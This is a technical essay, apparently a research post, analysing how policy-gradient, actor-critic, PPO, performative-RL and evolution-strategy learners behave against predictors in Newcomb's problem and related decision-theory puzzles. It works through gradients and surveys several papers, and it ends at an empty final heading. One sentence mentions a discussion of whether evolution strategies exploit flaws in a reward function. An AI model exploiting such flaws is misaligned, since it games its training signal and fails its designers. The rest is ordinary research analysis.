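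Actor-critic methods also train a critic to estimate values, and use its estimates in place of raw rewards. Many use the advantage, which measures how much better an action does than the policy's average. In a one-state problem, it is A(a) = q(a) − J. At p = 0.9, a perfect critic would give one-boxing an advantage of 9 − 9.5 = −0.5 and two-boxing 14 − 9.5 = +4.5. The average update is then 0.9 × 0.1 × (−0.5) + 0.1 × (−0.9) × 4.5 = −0.45 again. The critic's estimates are correct for the current policy, but the missing term depends on how they would change under another policy. One of several possible repairs is a critic that takes the policy as an input, which could supply this term.

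The natural policy gradient rescales the update to account for how strongly each parameter affects the action probabilities. In this problem the scaling factor is 1/(p(1 − p)), which turns an average update of −5p(1 − p) into −5. The update is still negative, so the learner moves toward two-boxing as before, but it no longer slows down as it approaches pure two-boxing.

Trust region policy optimization (TRPO) and proximal policy optimization (PPO) are more interesting, because their justification refers to the change in J between two policies. Both rest on a result called the performance difference lemma. With one state, the lemma reads

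J(π′) − J(π) = Σ_a π′(a) A_π(a)

so the advantages measured under an old policy π are enough to work out exactly how a new policy π′ will do. This would be very useful if it held here. Take the old policy to one-box with probability 0.9 and the new one with probability 0.8. The right-hand side is 0.8 × (−0.5) + 0.2 × 4.5 = +0.5, but the expected return actually drops from 9.5 to 9. The proof, which Rawat also gives, adds up the rewards that the new policy collects and identifies them with advantages under the old one. This requires the reward for an action to be the same whichever policy produced it.

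Real algorithms don't know the advantages for every state the new policy will visit, so TRPO maximizes an approximation, or surrogate. It takes actions recorded under the old policy and reweights their advantages by the ratio π′(a)/π(a), while limiting how far the new policy may move. The ratio corrects for the new policy choosing those actions more or less often than the old one, but it can't correct the rewards, which the predictor set based on the old policy. In an ordinary Markov decision process, Rawat explains, improving the surrogate within a small enough region guarantees that J improves. In Newcomb's problem, a smaller region only slows the decline in J, because changes that raise the surrogate already lower J at the starting policy.

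PPO, which Rawat calls the dominant method in large-scale applications, drops the explicit limit and instead stops rewarding changes once the ratio leaves a band between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, with ε usually 0.1 to 0.2. Starting from p = 0.9 with ε = 0.2 and exact advantages, the clipped objective rises from 0 to 0.10 as p falls to 0.88, where the ratio for two-boxing reaches its upper limit. It then rises more slowly to 0.18 at p = 0.72, where the ratio for one-boxing reaches its lower limit, and is flat after that. As p falls from 0.9 to 0.72, J falls from 9.5 to 8.6. The algorithm then collects fresh data, in which two-boxing is again ahead by 5, and repeats the process.

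### When the prediction matches the action

The standard estimator gets Newcomb's problem right if the predictor has the agent's random seed and so predicts the action the agent actually takes. The problem is then an ordinary Markov decision process, as Bell and colleagues pointed out, with a reward of 10 for one-boxing and 5 for two-boxing, and the assumption in step 4 holds.

At p = 0.9 the average update is 0.9 × 0.1 × 10 − 0.1 × 0.9 × 5 = +0.45. This is the true slope, so the learner follows the full-gradient columns in the table of updates. The expected return is 5 + 5p under both predictors, but the agent learns to one-box with this predictor and to two-box with the one that draws its own sample.

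The predictors that respond to exact probabilities behave differently again. The slopes below are in p, for a policy that one-boxes with probability 0.8:

| What the predictor responds to | Slope from the standard estimator | True slope of J |
|---|---|---|
| The action the agent will in fact take | +5 | +5 |
| A separate sample from the policy | −5 | +5 |
| Whether one-boxing is likelier than not | −5 | −5 |
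| Whether one-boxing is certain | −5 | −5 |

Under the last two rules, the estimator agrees with the true slope because a small change in p doesn't alter the prediction. If the predictor fills the box whenever one-boxing is more likely than not, a learner starting at p = 0.8 will one-box less, because this raises its expected return. It keeps lowering p, as it would with the full gradient, until p drops below one half and the expected return falls abruptly from about 12.5 to about 2.5.

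Some predictors fall between matching the action and reading the distribution. Suppose the predictor learns the agent's actual action with probability c and otherwise draws a separate sample from the policy. Within an episode, one-boxing then raises the chance of a full box by c, so it earns 10c − 5 more than two-boxing on average. The standard learner one-boxes if c is above a half and two-boxes if it is below. But J is 5 + 5p for every c, so one-boxing is always the best policy.

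The predictor's sample might also be one of the agent's earlier actions. Suppose the agent plays many rounds, and in each round the predictor expects it to repeat its previous action. One-boxing now lowers the current reward by 5 and raises the next round's reward by 10, which is worth 10γ after discounting. If the learner credits each action with the rewards of later rounds, it finds a difference of −5 + 10γ and learns to one-box whenever γ is above a half. This is correct, because the game is an ordinary Markov decision process whose state records the last action. If the learner treats each round as a separate episode, it finds only the −5 and learns to two-box. The self-driving cars described earlier are probably closer to the second case, since drivers form an opinion of a type of car over many trips and a learner may well treat each trip as an episode.

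### Do policy gradients work on pre-committed policies?

Policy-gradient methods one-box in Newcomb's problem when the predictor has the seed, but they do so because of what the predictor knows, not because they adjust a whole policy that then runs unchanged for an episode. A value-based learner also one-boxes there, and even a learner that had never represented a policy explicitly would do the same. The result therefore doesn't show that policy-gradient methods reach the updateless answer by choosing between pre-committed policies.

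When the predictor draws its own sample, the learner doesn't operate on commitments, even though it adjusts a policy. It chooses the direction of each update by comparing the action values 9 and 14 with the prediction held fixed, which is how a CDT agent compares the two acts. To operate on commitments, it would have to compare the average rewards of different policies, and the score-weighted rewards of a single policy don't contain that comparison.

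Even access to the seed isn't always enough. In counterfactual mugging, the payment on tails depends on what the agent would have done on heads. The agent never took that action in the episode, so the estimator can't credit it.

### What experiments have found

The closest early experiment, *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (Meyer, Feldmaier and Shen, 2016), used value-based learners. In its scenario, underwater robots decide whether to repair a leaking oil well. Repairing costs 2,000 if the predictor expected a repair and 4,000 if it didn't, while not repairing costs 1,000 or 3,000 respectively. Negating these costs, adding 4,000 and dividing by 200 gives rewards of 10, 0, 15 and 5, the same payoff matrix as Bell and colleagues' version of Newcomb's problem.

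The predictor was right with a fixed probability. One learner used SARSA, a value-based method similar to Q-learning, and another averaged the payoffs of each action. Both sometimes explored at random, and both played 10,000 rounds in each of 50 runs. They learned to repair, the equivalent of one-boxing, when the predictor's accuracy was well above 75%, and not to repair when it was well below. Near 75%, the SARSA learner chose roughly at random.

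Meyer and colleagues concluded that unmodified reinforcement learning finds the choice with the highest expected utility. That is true for this predictor because its accuracy was fixed given the action, so each action's average payoff didn't depend on the policy. A policy-gradient learner should switch choices at the same accuracy, since its estimator is correct when those average payoffs are fixed. The experiment doesn't show whether the conclusion holds for a predictor that reads the policy's probabilities.

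Nobody seems to have published an experiment that trains a standard policy-gradient learner on Newcomb's problem against a predictor that samples its policy. Aryal and colleagues used a predictor that responds to the policy, but their agent estimated no gradient, and Bell and colleagues ran only value-based learners. The prediction that such a learner will come to two-box therefore rests on the derivation. The derivation is fairly strong support for the one-parameter learner, since the average update can be worked out by hand. It is weaker support for large neural networks, whose parameters affect many situations at once.

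Such an experiment would take little compute, but it would be easy to stop too early. The average update is proportional to p(1 − p), so a learner whose probability of one-boxing, p, starts near 1 moves away from it very slowly. With a step size of 0.1, the average update takes about 200 steps to bring p from 0.99 down to one half, and about 2,000 steps from 0.999. In a short run from either starting point, the learner could appear to have settled on one-boxing.

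## How can the missing part of the gradient be recovered?

When a predictor samples the policy, the standard estimator credits the agent's action but leaves out the predictor's sample. In a simulated environment, the programmer can record that sample alongside the reward. A learner with access to the record can then credit both the action and the sample.

### Crediting the predictor's sample

Let a be the agent's action and b the predictor's sample. The corrected estimator adds their scores:

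(∇log π_θ(a) + ∇log π_θ(b)) M(a,b)

To check that this is unbiased, meaning that its average equals the true gradient, take the score part and the predictor part of ∇J and replace each ∇π with π ∇log π. Together they become

∇J(θ) = Σ_a Σ_b π_θ(a) π_θ(b) [∇log π_θ(a) + ∇log π_θ(b)] M(a,b)

The two draws are independent, so the pair (a,b) occurs with probability π_θ(a) π_θ(b), and the right-hand side is the estimator's average over episodes. The entries of M don't depend on θ, so nothing is missing. At p = 0.9 in the 10/0/15/5 game, the four kinds of episode now look like this:

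| Agent takes | Predictor's sample | Probability | Reward | Credit for the agent's action | Credit for the sample | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One box | One box | 0.81 | 10 | +1.0 | +1.0 | +2.0 |
| One box | Both boxes | 0.09 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both boxes | One box | 0.09 | 15 | −13.5 | +1.5 | −12.0 |
| Both boxes | Both boxes | 0.01 | 5 | −4.5 | −4.5 | −9.0 |
| **Average** | | | | **−0.45** | **+0.90** | **+0.45** |

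Dividing the averages by p(1 − p) = 0.09 gives the slopes in p, which are −5, +10 and +5. The learner does gradient ascent on J and comes to one-box. Subtracting a baseline still leaves the average update unchanged, because both scores average zero. A baseline of 9.5 reduces the standard deviation of the update from about 4.1 to 2.7.

The record has to include each prediction and how it was made. In the 10/0/11/1 game, the predictor sometimes tosses a coin instead of sampling from the agent's policy. The learner should credit the prediction b only in rounds where b was sampled from its policy. If it also credited the coin tosses, it would learn to one-box even against a predictor that only tosses coins, where two-boxing is better by 1. If the predictor samples with the agent's random seed, the action a and the prediction b are a single draw, and crediting it twice doubles the gradient without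 changing its direction. If the predictor acts on several samples, the gradient needs one score per sample.

The same correction works in counterfactual mugging. When the coin lands tails, the predictor samples what the policy would do on heads, and the learner credits that sample with the $10,000. The slope of the expected payoff with respect to the probability of paying is then −50 from the agent's own payments plus 5,000 from the predictor's samples. The total, 4,950, is the difference between the $5,050 average for a policy that pays and the $100 for one that refuses.

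### Differentiating a model of the response

Most environments don't provide an action that the predictor sampled from the policy. For example, drivers who cut in on cautious cars react to an impression of the policy, and no sampled action is recorded. In these environments, the learner needs r(a,π), the average reward for action a as a function of the policy, to add the missing term Σ_a π(a) ∇_θ r(a,π_θ) directly.

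If the learner knows the predictor's rule, it can compute the missing part of the gradient with ordinary calculus. In the 10/0/11/1 game, this gives 10(2α − 1), the predictor part found earlier.

The response can also take time to settle. Basu, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Policy Gradient*, describe a bank that approves loans above some credit score θ. Its approval rate g changes the average score μ of later applicants:

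μ_{t+1} = (1 − β)μ_t + β f(g(θ, μ_t))

where f is a bounded function and β sets how fast the population adjusts. A bank that treats today's applicants as fixed chooses a different θ from one that allows for the shift, and the two earned different average returns in simulation. Once the population has settled, μ = f(g(θ, μ)), and β drops out. Differentiating both sides gives

dμ/dθ = f′ g_θ / (1 − f′ g_μ)

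where g_θ and g_μ are the slopes of the approval rate in θ and μ. The bank multiplies dμ/dθ by the effect of μ on its utility and adds the result to the direct effect of θ. Nothing here requires a sample of the bank's decisions, but it does require f.

If the predictor's rule is unknown, the learner has to fit a model to data, and data from a single policy can't identify the slope. For example, one predictor might sample the policy, while another fills the box 90% of the time whatever the policy is. If the agent one-boxes with probability 0.9, both predictors produce the same mix of actions and rewards, but the slope of J is +5 with the first and −5 with the second. A critic that takes the policy as an input must also be trained on rewards from more than one policy before its slope is informative.

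The learner can tell the two predictors apart by trying two policies, though this takes a fair amount of data. Suppose it plays 2,500 episodes at p = 0.8 and 2,500 at p = 0.9, and compares how often the box was full. With the sampling predictor, that rate rises by about 0.10, with a standard error of 0.01. Dividing the rise by the change in p and multiplying by the prize gives a missing term of 10, with a standard error of 1. Halving the gap between the policies would double the standard error.

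### The policy-gradient theorem for environments that shift

*Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2022) named the study of learners whose policy changes the rewards and transitions they face. The word "performative" comes from earlier work on predictions that influence what they predict. Researchers in this field distinguish two goals. A performatively optimal policy has the highest return once the environment has responded to it, so it maximizes J. A performatively stable policy is the best policy for the environment it produces, with that environment held fixed. In Newcomb's problem, always one-boxing is optimal and earns 10, while always two-boxing is stable and earns 5.

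Each round of repeated retraining finds the best policy for the environment that the previous policy produced. Mandal and colleagues proved that this process converges to a stable policy under assumptions about the transitions and with a regularizer (a penalty that keeps the solution from changing abruptly). In Newcomb's problem without a regularizer, one round is enough to reach two-boxing.

Basu and colleagues aimed for the optimal policy instead, and theirs is the primary paper for the performative policy-gradient theorem. They start by repairing the performance difference lemma, on which TRPO and PPO rely. Their version adds the change in rewards and the change in transitions to the advantages. For one state it reads

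J(π′) − J(π) = Σ_a π′(a) [A_π(a) + r(a,π′) − r(a,π)]

When p falls from 0.9 to 0.8, the gain calculated from the advantages alone is 0.5. But each action's reward also drops by 1, because the box is full less often, so the true change is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5.

Their gradient theorem has two new terms for the same reason:

∇J(θ) = E[ Σ_t γ^t { A(s_t,a_t) (∇log π(a_t|s_t) + ∇log P(s_{t+1}|s_t,a_t)) + ∇r(s_t,a_t) } ]

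P and r now depend on θ through the policy. The term ∇r is the change in the reward for a fixed action, and ∇log P accounts for changes in where an action leads.

If A(s,a) is the exact advantage, the transition term in the formula vanishes. A(s,a) is then the same whatever the next state turns out to be, and the average of ∇log P over next states is zero, as for any score. In Newcomb's problem, suppose that finding the box full or empty counts as the next state, that taking the second box gives an immediate reward of 5, and that reaching "full" is worth 10. With exact advantages, the ∇log P term contributes 0, so the learner still two-boxes. Weighting ∇log P by the value of the state actually reached gives the correct contribution, p × (1/p) × 10 = 10. The algorithm that Basu and colleagues propose avoids the problem because it estimates each advantage from the rewards that followed, which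 depend on the next state.

The crediting estimator for Newcomb's problem is a special case. If the predictor samples the policy, the probability of the prediction b is π(b), and the learner can calculate its score, ∇log π(b). In general, ∇log P and ∇r are properties of the environment that the learner doesn't know. Rawat describes the ordinary theorem as replacing a question about how the system changes with a simpler one about how scores correlate with values. The performative theorem partly brings back the question of how the system changes.

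### What the convergence proofs assume

Basu and colleagues prove a convergence result for softmax policies, bounded rewards, and rewards and transitions that change smoothly with the policy. They also work out the case where transitions follow an exponential-family formula and rewards are linear in the policy's parameters, so that the derivatives are available. Their bound on the distance from the best return contains a leftover that more training doesn't remove:

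(1 + C)(L_r + L_P R_max) / (1 − γ)²

L_r and L_P measure how strongly rewards and transitions respond to the policy, and R_max is the largest reward. C is at least 1, and grows when the current policy rarely does what the best policy does. The leftover is zero if the environment doesn't respond to the policy. In the 10/0/15/5 game, changing p changes both actions' rewards by ten times as much, so L_r is 20. Even when γ is 0, the leftover is at least 40, but the worst policy is only 5 below the best. The theorem therefore gives no useful guarantee for Newcomb's problem, although following the exact gradient would lead to one-boxing.

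*Performative Policy Gradient* tests its new algorithm on a small gridworld, with 20 random seeds and 1,000 updates. The algorithm reached an average return of about 18, while a retraining method stayed near 0. This is decent evidence that aiming for stability can greatly reduce return, but it comes from one environment, which the paper calls the only benchmark available for such algorithms. The abstract describes optimal policies as those that remain optimal under the shifts they cause. That description fits stable policies better, and only the definition in the body of the paper matches J.

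*Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* assumes the environment's derivatives are unknown and estimates the full gradient by evaluating slightly perturbed policies. It proves that this method converges to within any error ε of the optimal policy, using on the order of ε⁻⁴ log(1/ε) policy evaluations. The proof assumes that the environment responds smoothly and that the agent visits every state often enough. The method also adds a bonus for randomness, whose weight λ must be large compared with the environment's response.

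For Newcomb's problem, with γ = 0 and the rewards divided by 15 to fit the paper's scale, that last condition requires λ to be at least about 3.8. With a bonus that large, the policy that maximizes J plus the bonus one-boxes only about 52% of the time. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. In this game, J plus the bonus has a single peak for any positive λ, and a small λ puts that peak close to always one-boxing. The conditions in both proofs are much stricter than this example needs, probably because the proofs have to cover environments in which J has many peaks.

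### An agent that might be the simulation

The sum −5 + 10 also has an interpretation in decision theory, based on Neal's point that someone whom the predictor simulates can't tell whether she is the real agent or the simulation. In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) study what causal decision theory recommends to such an agent. Beliefs like hers, about who or where one is, are called self-locating beliefs.

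With Nozick's prizes and a predictor that always runs a simulation, the agent might think there is a one-half probability that she is the simulation. If she is, one-boxing causes the predictor to put in the million. If she is the real agent, one-boxing costs her $1,000. The expected advantage of one-boxing is 0.5 × 1,000,000 − 0.5 × 1,000 = $499,500, so a causal decision theorist one-boxes without appealing to evidence about what is already in the box. She must care about the real agent's money even though she may be a simulation, because a copy that cared only about what happened to itself would have no reason to one-box.

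Cooper and colleagues then consider a predictor that is right 75% of the time. It tosses a coin, and on heads it fills the box with probability one half. On tails, it simulates the agent and fills the box if the simulation one-boxes. An agent who always one-boxes averages $750,000 and one who always two-boxes averages $251,000, a difference of $499,000.

How likely is she to be the simulation? The answer depends on a dispute about the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which an experimenter wakes a person once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, erasing her memory in between. "Halfers" hold that on waking she should still give heads a probability of one half. "Thirders" say one third, because a third of the expected awakenings follow heads. The 75% predictor has the same structure, with one choice on heads and two on tails:

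| Situation | Expected number per game | Probability, thirding | Probability, halving | Gain from one-boxing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real agent after heads | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 | −$1,000 |
| Real agent after tails | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/4 | −$1,000 |
| Simulation after tails | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/4 | +$1,000,000 |
| **Expected gain** | | **$332,667** | **$249,250** | |

Multiplying each gain by its expected number and adding the results gives −500 − 500 + 500,000 = $499,000, which is the slope of J. Thirding divides the same expected numbers by their total, 1.5, so that they add up to one. The causal advantage of one-boxing under thirding is therefore always the slope of J divided by the expected number of choice points (here $499,000 / 1.5 ≈ $332,667), so it always has the same sign as the slope.

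The crediting estimator adds up one score for every draw from the policy, so it has the same sum. In the 10/0/15/5 game, an agent who is equally likely to be either copy gains 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 by one-boxing, and multiplying by the two choice points gives a slope of 5. The standard policy-gradient estimator corresponds to an agent who is certain she is the real one, so it gives a slope of −5.

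### Where halving goes wrong

A halfer also one-boxes with Nozick's prizes, because the million is so large, but takes both boxes when the prizes are 10 and 4. With these prizes, always one-boxing against the 75% predictor averages 7.5 and always two-boxing averages 6.5. A thirder calculates that one-boxing gains 10/3 − 8/3 = 0.67, which is the difference between those averages divided by 1.5. A halfer calculates a gain of 0.25 × 10 − 0.75 × 4 = −0.5.

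The halfer's answer also depends on details of the predictor that don't affect the payoffs. Suppose the predictor always simulates the agent, then follows the simulation's choice with probability 0.75 and does the opposite otherwise. It fills the box as often as before under every policy. But every game now has one real agent and one simulation, so halfers and thirders both assign probability one half to being the simulation. One-boxing as the simulation raises the chance of a full box from 0.25 to 0.75, so the expected gain from one-boxing is 0.5 × 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 4 = +0.5. The halfer therefore one-boxes under this mechanism, while the thirder one-boxes under both. Cooper and colleagues prove in general that, with thirding, the policies that causal decision theory allows don't depend on which simulation model represents the problem.

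A learner can make the halfer's mistake by accident if it credits both draws but then averages over the number of draws in each episode, perhaps to keep long episodes from dominating the update. Each draw in a tails episode then counts half as much. The average update is proportional to L/4 − 3s/4, where L is the large prize and s the small one, which is the same as the halfer's calculation. With prizes of 10 and 4, the learner comes to two-box against the coin-tossing version of the 75% predictor. Summing the credits instead of averaging them avoids the error.

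### Predictors that don't run simulations

Many environments depend on the agent's policy without running a copy of it. Cooper and colleagues extend thirding to these cases. They call each part of the environment that depends on the policy a "dependant", and F_j(π) is the behaviour of dependant j under policy π. If F_j is a suitable polynomial, some number of samples from the policy can reproduce it, and the agent can treat each sample as a place where she might be. But some smooth responses have no such model. Suppose the predictor fills the box with probability 4p(1 − p) when the agent one-boxes with probability p. It then always fills the box for an agent that tosses a fair coin and never does for one that always two-boxes. A predictor that used N samples would therefore have to leave the box empty whenever all N were two-boxing. But a fair coin produces N such samples with probability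 1/2^N, so the coin-tossing agent would sometimes find the box empty.

Their broader method, which they call generalised generalised thirding, needs only the derivative of F_j. Each dependant gets a weight ρ_j, and a function τ_j gives what the dependant would do if the agent, deciding in its place, took action a. They choose ρ_j and τ_j so that a small change of policy from π toward π′ changes the dependant's behaviour by the right amount:

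F_j(π + ε(π′ − π)) ≈ F_j(π) + ε ρ_j [Σ_a π′(a) τ_j(a) − F_j(π)]

The agent's credence in being a dependant is proportional to ρ_j times the expected number of times it acts. Several choices of ρ_j and τ_j can satisfy the equation. They give different credences, as the two mechanisms for the 75% predictor did, but lead to the same recommended policies. Cooper and colleagues prove that if every F_j is differentiable, causal decision theory with these beliefs allows a policy π exactly when no small step from π toward any single action raises J. An ex ante optimal policy meets this condition, so causal decision theory always allows it.

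The converse fails because the test looks only at small steps. Their example is a prisoner's dilemma between Dorothea and her twin Theodora. Theodora decides twice, with no memory of the first time, and her cooperation counts only if she cooperates on both occasions. If Dorothea cooperates with probability p, Theodora cooperates on each occasion with probability F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³. Dorothea's expected utility is then 2(1 − p) + 3F(p)², and three policies pass the test:

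| Dorothea's probability of cooperating | Expected utility | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.08 | −2, but p can't go lower |
| about 0.36 | 1.68 | 0, the lowest point |
| about 0.88 | 2.19 | 0, the highest point |

At 0.36, Dorothea is indifferent between her two actions, even though every other policy would serve her better. Sampling Dorothea three times and following the majority with probability 5/6 reproduces each of Theodora's decisions. Dorothea then assigns probability 6/7 to being one of Theodora's six simulations. These beliefs are exactly right, but the policy at 0.36 still satisfies causal decision theory, because the theory compares single acts while holding the rest of the policy fixed. Dorothea can therefore confirm that her policy is a stationary point without learning whether it is a good one.

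These results also require each copy or dependant to randomize independently whenever it acts. A simulation that shares the agent's random seed would violate this assumption, which Cooper and colleagues show is necessary.

Discontinuous predictor responses are a more basic obstacle. Under Nozick's rule about agents that randomize, J jumps from nearly 0 to 10 when one-boxing becomes certain, and no finite weight ρ_j can represent that jump.

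Cooper and colleagues show that no other theory of self-locating belief that meets two conditions can fill the gap in every case. The theory must give no credence to situations that never occur, and whenever an exact copy of the agent might exist, it must give some credence to being that copy, whose action then follows the agent's choice. They prove that there is a decision problem with a discontinuous response in which causal decision theory, combined with any such theory, rejects the only ex ante optimal policy.

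## Do evolution strategies evaluate the whole policy?

Evolution strategies (ES) are search methods that try out slightly altered copies of a policy and move toward the copies that earned the most. The learner doesn't need a derivative of the predictor's response or a record of what the predictor sampled. It only needs the reward that each altered policy earned. Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, describe a simple version that repeats three steps:

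1. Draw n vectors of random noise, ε₁ to εₙ, with one entry per parameter. Each entry comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1.
2. For each vector, run the policy with parameters θ + σεᵢ and record its total reward Fᵢ. The number σ sets how far the altered policies lie from θ, the centre.
3. Multiply each reward by its noise vector, average the products, divide by σ, and move the centre in that direction:

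θ ← θ + α × (1/nσ) Σᵢ Fᵢ εᵢ

On average, this step follows the gradient of a smoothed version of the expected return:

J_σ(θ) = E[J(θ + σε)]

J_σ is the average return of the policies scattered around θ. The proof uses the same log-derivative identity as the score-function estimator, but applies it to the distribution of parameter vectors. Write x = θ + σε for one altered policy. The derivative of the log-probability of drawing x, with respect to θ, is (x − θ)/σ² = ε/σ, and therefore

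∇J_σ(θ) = E[J(θ + σε) ε] / σ

The policy-gradient theorem assumes that each action's reward does not depend on the policy. The ES formula assumes that a parameter vector x has the same return whichever centre the learner sampled it around. In a Newcomblike decision process this is true by definition, because J(x) already includes the environment's response to x. The learner can therefore follow the full gradient without knowing how the predictor works.

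### Which policy does the predictor read?

Suppose the learner plays the 10/0/15/5 game and its only parameter is p, the probability of one-boxing. The centre is p = 0.8 and σ is 0.05. To keep the numbers simple, the noise is +1 or −1 with equal probability, so the learner tests p = 0.85 and p = 0.75. If the predictor samples from the policy under test, the average rewards are 9.25 and 8.75. Multiplying each reward by its noise value, averaging and dividing by σ gives (9.25 − 8.75)/2/0.05 = +5, the true slope of J.

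Now suppose the predictor reads some other policy, which one-boxes with probability m. A policy that one-boxes with probability p′ then earns 5 + 10m − 5p′. The noise changes p′ but not m, so the learner measures only the loss from giving up the second box.

| Policy that the predictor samples from | Reward when testing 0.85 | Reward when testing 0.75 | Slope from ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| The altered policy under test | 9.25 | 8.75 | +5 |
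| The centre (0.8) | 8.75 | 9.25 | −5 |
| An old copy that one-boxed half the time | 5.75 | 6.25 | −5 |
| The centre with fresh noise of its own | 8.75 | 9.25 | −5 |

In the last three rows the learner moves toward two-boxing, just as it would with the standard policy gradient. ES therefore finds the full gradient only if the predictor responds to the same parameter vector that earns the reward. If this holds in a fraction c of the episodes and the predictor reads the centre in the rest, the slope is 10c − 5, which is positive only when c is above 1/2.

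That fraction can depend on how long each test lasts. Suppose the other drivers in the self-driving example need 100 trips to notice that a car has changed its habits, and until then respond as if it still followed the centre policy. If rewards follow the Newcomb matrix, a test of 150 trips gives c = 1/3 and a slope of −1.7, while a test of 400 trips gives c = 3/4 and a slope of +2.5.

Testing all the altered policies at once can also break the condition. If 30 differently altered cars share the same roads and drivers respond only to the average car, each car contributes a thirtieth of the drivers' impression. The slope is then −5 + 10/30 ≈ −4.7. Each altered policy needs its own predictor, or at least one that can distinguish it from the others.

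### Is this the same gradient as in reinforcement learning?

Researchers often describe ES as another way to estimate the gradient that reinforcement learning follows. OpenAI's *Evolution strategies as a scalable alternative to reinforcement learning* (2017), a post that accompanied the paper by Salimans and colleagues, describes the two methods as having the same objective, expected reward. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Replacing RL w/ Parameter-based Evolutionary Strategies* objected that ES is "literally just estimating" the gradient of expected reward, and so should not behave very differently. The thread was about whether ES is less prone to exploiting flaws in a reward function, and did not discuss predictors.

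In an ordinary Markov decision process, the remark is right when σ is small. With a larger σ, ES maximizes the smoothed return J_σ, as a commenter later acknowledged in the thread. In Newcomb's problem, the remark is wrong even for a tiny σ if the predictor reads the altered policy. The two methods share the objective J, but the standard policy-gradient estimate is −5 and the ES estimate is +5. If the predictor instead reads the unaltered policy at the centre, both estimates are −5 and the remark holds.

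The OpenAI post also describes ES, more usefully, as the REINFORCE algorithm for an agent whose "action" is to emit a whole parameter vector. Under this description, a predictor that reads the altered policy reads the action the agent took, as the earlier predictor with the random seed did, so REINFORCE works. A predictor that reads the centre responds to the distribution of these actions, and REINFORCE omits that response for the same reason as before.

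A policy-gradient method that chose among whole policies would also find +5, so backpropagation doesn't cause the error. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (2022) uses this idea in games where the other player learns. In its "meta-game", each move is a choice of policy for the underlying game, and the reward is the return from playing that policy. The opponent updates its own policy as play goes on. The method can train the player that chooses the policies without access to the opponent's learning rule. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), the training can use either PPO or an evolution strategy, and in the repeated prisoner's dilemma the resulting player did better against every opponent tested than it would have under mutual cooperation. An opponent that learns from play is not a predictor, but it does respond to the policy being scored.

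*Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* comes closest to giving a theory of the +5 case. It perturbs the action probabilities themselves, in directions that keep their sum at one. The probabilities must also stay above a minimum, because the gradient of the method's randomness bonus grows without limit as a probability approaches zero.

### How many episodes does it take?

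In practice a learner doesn't know an altered policy's average reward and has to estimate it from a few runs. In Newcomb's problem, a single reward varies far more than the quarter of a point between 9 and 9.25. Suppose the learner plays one episode per noise draw and wants to estimate the slope of +5 with a standard error of 1. At p = 0.8 and σ = 0.05, the formula as written needs about 40,000 episodes. Most of the noise in the estimate comes from multiplying ε by a large reward that barely depends on ε.

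Subtracting the average reward first reduces the number to about 7,900. The two-point estimate that Salimans and colleagues call mirrored sampling, which tests both θ + σε and θ − σε and uses half the difference, needs the same number. The crediting estimator, which uses the predictor's recorded sample, needs only about 300, so estimating without knowing the predictor's mechanism takes about 26 times as many here.

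A two-point estimate does better than subtracting an average if the two runs share some of their randomness, for example by using the same test questions. Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, found no benefit from the two-point estimate when they trained a language model on arithmetic word problems. They suggest that two altered models soon write different answers to the same question, so their rewards are no longer closely related.

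Larger perturbations require fewer episodes. In the same game, the number falls from 7,900 to about 1,900 at σ = 0.1 and 375 at σ = 0.2, where the learner compares policies that one-box with probability 1 and 0.6. J is linear here, so the average slope is +5 at every σ. If J were curved, a large σ would give the average slope over a wide region, which might differ from the slope at the centre.

Salimans and colleagues show that the variance of a simple policy-gradient estimate grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps in an episode, because each action adds its own term, whereas the ES estimate has a single noise vector however long the episode lasts. But ES has more directions to search when the policy has more parameters. For general non-smooth problems, the number of optimization steps grows in proportion to the number of parameters, though Salimans and colleagues argue that in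 practice it depends on how many of those directions affect the return.

### What smoothing does to sharp responses

A predictor that reacts in jumps can mislead gradient ascent even when the gradient is exact. Imagine one that rounds the policy's probability of one-boxing to the nearest tenth and fills the box with that probability. Between jumps, a small increase in p changes nothing in the prediction and costs the agent the second box, so the slope is −5. Over longer distances the expected return rises by 5 per unit of p, as before. At p = 0.8 with normally distributed noise, the outcome for ES depends on σ:

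| σ | Slope of the smoothed return |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | −5.0 |
| 0.02 | −3.2 |
| 0.03 | +1.6 |
| 0.05 | +4.9 |

The nearest jumps are at 0.75 and 0.85. When σ is 0.01, hardly any altered policies cross one. When σ is 0.05, about a third do, and their rewards show the upward trend.

Smoothing can also keep the learner away from a sudden drop in return. Suppose the predictor fills the box whenever p, the probability of one-boxing, is above one half. Exact gradient ascent lowers p past one half, and the box is then left empty. With σ = 0.05, the smoothed return peaks at p = 0.62, because closer to one half the box would be empty for too many of the altered policies. The policy at 0.62 earns 11.9, a little less than the 12.5 available just above one half.

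ES with a softmax policy fails under Nozick's rule, which leaves the box empty for anyone who randomizes, because no altered policy is ever certain to one-box. This problem goes away if every altered policy takes the action with the higher parameter. Each policy then earns either 10 or 5, and the smoothed return rises steadily as the parameters move toward one-boxing. OpenAI's experiments used deterministic policies like these, which ES permits because the noise in the parameters already makes the policies vary.

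But the noise has to change what the policies do. If the centre's preference for two-boxing is three times σ, there is only a 4% chance that any of 30 altered policies one-boxes, and if none does, the learner gets no signal. Salimans and colleagues had the same problem with Atari games, where some altered networks pressed one button regardless of what was on the screen, so they changed the networks to make them more sensitive to the image.

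### What selection acts on

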